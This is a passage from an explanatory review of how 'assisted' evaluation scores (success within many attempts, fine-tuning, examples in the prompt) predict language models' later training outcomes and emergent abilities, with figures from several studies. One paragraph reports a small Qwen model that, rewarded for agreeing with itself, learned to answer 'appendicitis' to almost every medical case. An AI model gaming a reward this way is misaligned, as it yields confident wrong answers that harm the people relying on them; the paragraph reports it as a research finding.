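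Kang and colleagues estimated this measure from 256 attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem in 4 of them, its single-attempt score on that problem is only 1.6%, but a random set of 64 attempts has a 69% chance of including a success. The measure can therefore detect an ability that barely affects an ordinary score.

Success within 64 attempts is itself an assisted score, since the model gets many tries and someone else picks out the right answer. So one assisted score predicted the outcome of training much better than another. The better predictor resembled the training that followed, just as a dynamic test of decoding resembles later reading lessons.

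The evidence covers only mathematics, one method of reinforcement learning and models with up to 12 billion parameters. The table also omits Qwen3-4B, because its versions had such similar final scores that there was little difference to predict. Kang and colleagues found that predicting the size of the final score was sometimes harder than ranking the versions. For Mistral, when the number of examples and repetitions varied, success within 64 attempts explained an average of 57% of the variance in final scores, with a standard error of 32 percentage points.

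A model's success rate within many attempts is also not a fixed limit on what training can achieve. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which supervised training followed by reinforcement learning mostly made models more consistent, but applying reinforcement learning directly to partly trained base models could also raise their success rate within many attempts.

### Choosing between models of the same size

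In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) compared models of the same size. They made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by continuing its training with different data and objectives, then fine-tuned each variant on three groups of tasks. For each of the 1,225 pairs of variants, they checked whether measurements taken before fine-tuning predicted which one would do better afterward. Guessing would be right half the time.

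| Measurement before fine-tuning | Commonsense questions | Questions with documents supplied | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Error in filling gaps in a text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score with examples in the prompt, same tasks | 57% | 77% | 47% |
| Score with examples in the prompt, questions with documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Perplexity predicted results worse than guessing, although Zhang and colleagues had found it a good predictor for base models. Those models differed greatly in size, and larger models usually predict text better and perform better after fine-tuning. Here the models were all the same size but had different training objectives. Variants trained to fill gaps may have become worse at predicting the next word but easier to fine-tune.

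Scores obtained with examples in the prompt are also assisted scores, since examples are a mild form of help. For questions answered from memory, these scores predicted the result of training on the same tasks no better than chance. Scores on questions with documents predicted the results for all three groups better. A model's response to examples in a prompt may therefore reveal little about its response to training, even on the same task.

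Zeng and colleagues also trained a program to combine all the measurements. It still got about a quarter of the pairs wrong, and it did worst when the two variants finished close together. Errors on close pairs matter less to a developer who only wants to discard the weakest candidates. All 50 variants came from one model, so the results may differ for other models.

### Forecasting what stronger models will do

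Assisted scores can be most informative when every unaided score is at chance. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get stronger. Weaker models do no better than guessing, and scores start to rise only beyond some point. Unaided tests of the weaker models have a floor effect, so their scores don't help predict that rise.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models leave the floor earlier, and that more fine-tuning data moves the point earlier still. They measured a model's strength by its loss in predicting text, where a lower loss means a stronger model. The loss at which scores start to rise followed this formula:

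E = k × (log D)^α + C

Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The researchers fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data and estimated k, α and C by fitting the curve to the results. They then extended the curve down to the few examples that would fit in a prompt, to forecast how strong a model must be to do the task without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues made the forecasts with OpenLLaMA models of 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. On the MMLU and GSM8K benchmarks, they could forecast the point using models trained with about a quarter of the computing needed to reach it. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, they needed models trained with about half. They note that these ranges are far smaller than the thousandfold range over which OpenAI had forecast scores on tasks where models were already above chance.

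This is closer to predictive validity than agreement between benchmarks is, because the weaker models' assisted scores predicted something that happened later in scaling. Dynamic tests help with beginning readers for a similar reason. The study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues supports the basic finding with a wider set of models, in which fine-tuning on 64,000 examples cut the compute needed to score above chance on MMLU by a factor of about 23.

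Snell and colleagues also tried APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which each of the three Llama 2 models they tested solved less than 0.2% of the problems. They forecast that scores would start to rise at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this forecast, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

They do not know why fine-tuning moves the point. It may bring out an ability the weaker model already has, or it may speed up the development of a new one. The forecasts work equally well either way, so their success is not evidence that the weaker models had a hidden ability.

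### Different help, different scores

The choice of training data can change an assisted score substantially. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model on four different sets of 1,000 examples, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points. Scores from their own method, which uses a single labelled problem, varied by less than 1 point when they changed that problem. Their method is therefore more repeatable, but its scores could still be too low.

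The method also needs that labelled problem. When Wang and Heckel left it out, a small Qwen model learned to answer "appendicitis" to almost every medical case, because it was rewarded for agreeing with itself whether or not it was right. Its accuracy was 25%, much lower than with the labelled problem. An evaluator who had tested the model only without the labelled problem might have concluded that it could not diagnose patients. Wang and Heckel add that rewarding agreement is unsuitable for writing programs, where two correct answers can look quite different.

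The number of models can also make the evidence look broader than it is. Of the 61 models that Zhang and colleagues ranked, 26 belong to the Qwen family. Related models share data and training methods, so their results are not independent. Most of the other studies use one to three base models. Evaluators often can't extend this work to the strongest commercial models, because some companies restrict fine-tuning and many benchmarks no longer come with training data.

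Even a well-measured assisted score shows only what one kind of help achieved. For example, the distilled DeepSeek model began as the same base model that Wang and Heckel aligned but ended with a higher score, so alignment had not brought the base model to the highest level it could reach with more training. Whether the difference counts as the base model's hidden potential depends on whether learning from a much stronger model counts as bringing out an ability or supplying one.
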